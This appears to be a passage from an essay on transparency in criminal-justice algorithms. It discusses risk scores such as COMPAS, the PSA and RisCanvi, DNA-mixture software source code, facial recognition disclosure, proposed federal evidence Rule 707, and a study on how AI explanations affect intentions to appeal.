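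The trial judge later said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his view and would have given the same sentence without them. But the scores could do that only if they added new evidence. COMPAS draws on a person's criminal history, which the judge had already considered. If most of Loomis's score came from that history, the judge was largely counting the same facts twice, but he could not have checked this without the formula. *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making* (Dancy and Zalnieriute, 2026), which draws on interviews with judges and lawyers, found that relying on predictive tools isn't always compatible with the openness that courts owe the public.

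### The right to a glass box

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Cynthia Rudin think that publishing black-box models wouldn't be enough. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that defendants should have a right to "glass box" AI, meaning systems that people can fully interpret. Their argument has four steps:

1. Black boxes don't predict better in criminal justice. Short rule lists, for instance, have matched COMPAS.
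2. Criminal records contain many errors and may reflect unequal treatment by race and income. Lawyers and judges can catch these problems only if they can see how a system uses the records.
3. The state therefore gains little from a black box, while the defendant may lose their liberty.
4. So courts should presume that any AI in a criminal case must be interpretable, and the government should need strong evidence to justify an exception.

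They don't claim that courts should use AI at all. Their first step is convincing for risk scores, which use a table of facts about each person. It is weaker for facial recognition, because complex networks have a real advantage with images, and a police force might be able to justify an exception there.

Levey and Hagemann object that transparency rules can't work for machine learning because its methods are inherently opaque, and that forced disclosure would undermine trade secrets and competition. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* describes and disputes their argument. The opacity argument doesn't rebut Garrett and Rudin, who want courts to use a different kind of model. The trade secrets argument is stronger, although Rudin's proposal to pay developers a lump sum would partly address it.

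### A score with public points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which advises judges on whether to release people before trial, came from a charitable foundation that gave it to courts for free. It wasn't open at first. San Francisco's court began using it in 2016 under an agreement that barred the court from disclosing anything about it, as TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* reports. The formula is now public. This is the part that rates the risk of missing a court hearing:

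| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Had another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 |
| Has any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed one hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Missed two or more hearings in the past two years | 4 |
| Missed a hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. Suppose a man has an earlier conviction and missed two hearings last year. His total is 5, which converts to a score of 5. If his lawyer proves that one of the missed hearings was another man's, his total falls to 3 and his score to 4. Rodríguez couldn't make this argument about his own score.

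The lawyer can also object to the rule itself, which counts a missed court date the same way whether the defendant missed the bus or fled the state. Each county also decides how to act on a score of 5, so the same score might lead to detention in one county and text-message reminders in another. An open formula doesn't settle these disputes, but it lets both sides see what they are arguing about.

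An interpretable model can't reveal what is wrong with the records it was trained on. Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two districts commit another offence. If police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model trained on arrests will rate people from the first district as twice as risky. Anyone reading its points can see that past arrests count, but not that police catch a larger share of offenders in one district. To detect that, an auditor would need other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims. The digital rights group EFF, in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), accordingly asks that government systems be auditable as well as interpretable and explainable.

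An open formula makes a ban on particular inputs easy to enforce. In its *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), the Computing Community Consortium, a body of US computer scientists, accepts that facts about a defendant's housing, job, family or education may help in recommending support, but would never allow them to count towards detention. A defence lawyer can check whether the PSA meets that standard by reading its formula.

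### What judges did with open scores

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a points-based risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges released only slightly more people as a result and gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges overruled score-based recommendations for release without a money bond more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

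Virginia gives judges a points worksheet for sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the worksheet rates as high risk. This leniency may be reasonable, because many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do. A judge who wants to make that allowance can use a score that shows how many points came from age.

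In the best-designed study, Kosuke Imai and colleagues arranged for a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, to see the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others, in effect at random. They reported in 2023 that seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

None of these studies compared an open score with a secret one, so they can't show whether openness helps judges decide. They do suggest that judges often disregard even a score they can read. The case for an open score therefore depends mainly on its value to defendants, who can use it to find errors and challenge the rule.

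### A prison score in Catalonia

According to The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025), Garrett and Rudin support their proposal by citing the EU's GDPR and a companion directive that restricts the use of AI in criminal investigations and requires assessments of the risk to people's rights.

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions on leave and parole. Staff rate an inmate on 43 factors, such as criminal history and family support, and the software classes risks, including that of violent reoffending, as low, medium or high. Staff can change the result, but the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that they did so in only about 3% of cases. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, found in 2024 that many inmates knew little about the tool. The list of factors is public, but it is of limited use to inmates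 who don't know their own ratings or how much each one counted.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned crime prediction based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban probably does not cover a tool such as RisCanvi, which also uses a person's record and the judgment of staff.

### Source code for DNA software

Defendants face similar secrecy over evidence of guilt. Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people, and software estimates how strongly the mixture points to the suspect. It calculates

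likelihood ratio = P(DNA results if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results if an unrelated person did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA than if they didn't. The figure depends on assumptions in the program, such as how many people contributed and how often the laboratory fails to detect part of someone's DNA. A jury that hears only the ratio can't judge those assumptions.

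In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its own program. Garrett and Rudin report that the disclosure raised several concerns about accuracy and that the city stopped using the program. In 2019, another judge called the program a "black box" and cited estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50% for samples from four or more people.

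Other courts have protected such code. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court refused independent experts access to the code of a program called TrueAllele, partly because the company couldn't sell software that was available for free. In California, Billy Ray Johnson received a sentence of life without parole in 2015 after prosecutors relied on TrueAllele. His lawyer offered to sign an order protecting the code, but the company refused to release it, according to WNYC's *The Tech Trade Secrets That May Be Harming the Criminal Justice System* (2017). New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele results in 2022, relying partly on validation studies that involved the developer.

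A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. It ordered prosecutors to give the defence TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, so that defence experts could examine the program before a judge decided whether to admit the results. This seems the better rule, because a protective order lets experts look for faults while keeping the code from competitors, which addresses most of the Pennsylvania court's concern.

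But disclosing the source code doesn't make the program interpretable. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and its developer estimated that an expert would take eight and a half years to read them all. The defence also needs to run the program on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known, to measure how often it is wrong. The code can then help explain the errors.

### A facial recognition match

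Police often use facial recognition to find a suspect and then rely on witnesses in court. After a 2019 robbery in New Jersey, New York police compared an image from security footage with their database and got Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs.

Those identifications are weaker evidence than they seem. If software wrongly matches one in a million strangers, a search of 10 million faces will produce about ten false matches. They will all resemble the robber, because the software selects faces by resemblance, so a witness may easily pick any of them.

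In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence was entitled to information about the facial recognition search, including the software's identity and error rates, any edits to the image, the other candidates returned and the analyst's qualifications. Few people can follow how a neural network compares faces, so the list of other candidates may be more useful to Arteaga than the code. If another man on the list lived near the crime scene, Arteaga's lawyer could ask why police hadn't investigated him.

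### Proposed Rule 707

Federal courts test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702. A party might avoid that test by presenting a program's output through a witness who only ran the program. In 2025 the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes a revised version in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The revised rule would require anyone offering AI output without an expert witness to notify the other side and show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, applied reliably to the case. They would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the result.

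Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert explain the training and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. The note also tells judges to ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. The draft therefore favours explanation by default, as Garrett and Rudin would want, but allows good test results to rebut that presumption, as London might.

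The rule would leave large gaps even if the judiciary adopted it. The federal evidence rules generally don't apply to bail or sentencing, where courts use risk scores. The rule also wouldn't cover a facial recognition search that police used only as a lead, because nobody would offer the match as evidence at trial. Defendants would still need the kind of disclosure that Arteaga won.

The rule is not close to adoption. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026, and the judiciary's standing committee also chose not to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI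 project. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee planned to consult technology specialists in the autumn.

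### Explanations that discourage appeals

Courts may have their own reasons to explain AI. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read a general explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

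| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (general), 4.33 (this recommendation) |

In the study, explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That is a benefit, since people who lose a case still deserve respectful treatment. Whether appealing less is good for them depends on whether the ruling was right, and the reported results don't separate right rulings from wrong ones.

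Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, and 100 of those rulings are wrong. If explanations reduced the share who appeal from 60% to 45% for correct and wrong rulings alike, 135 fewer people would appeal a correct ruling. But 15 fewer would appeal a wrong one, and in a criminal court some of them could stay in prison as a result.

The general explanation is more worrying because it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific explanation, although it gave people nothing to check in their own case. They might reasonably have concluded that the system was usually reliable, but a confident description of a bad system could have the same effect. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) links the right to an explanation to the value of being able to contest a decision, and by that standard lower interest in appealing isn't a success in itself.

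The experiment could test this by giving some participants a ruling that relies on an obvious mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. A good explanation would make those people more likely to appeal and the others less likely. An explanation that discouraged both groups equally would help the court avoid appeals without helping people recognise when they had been wronged.
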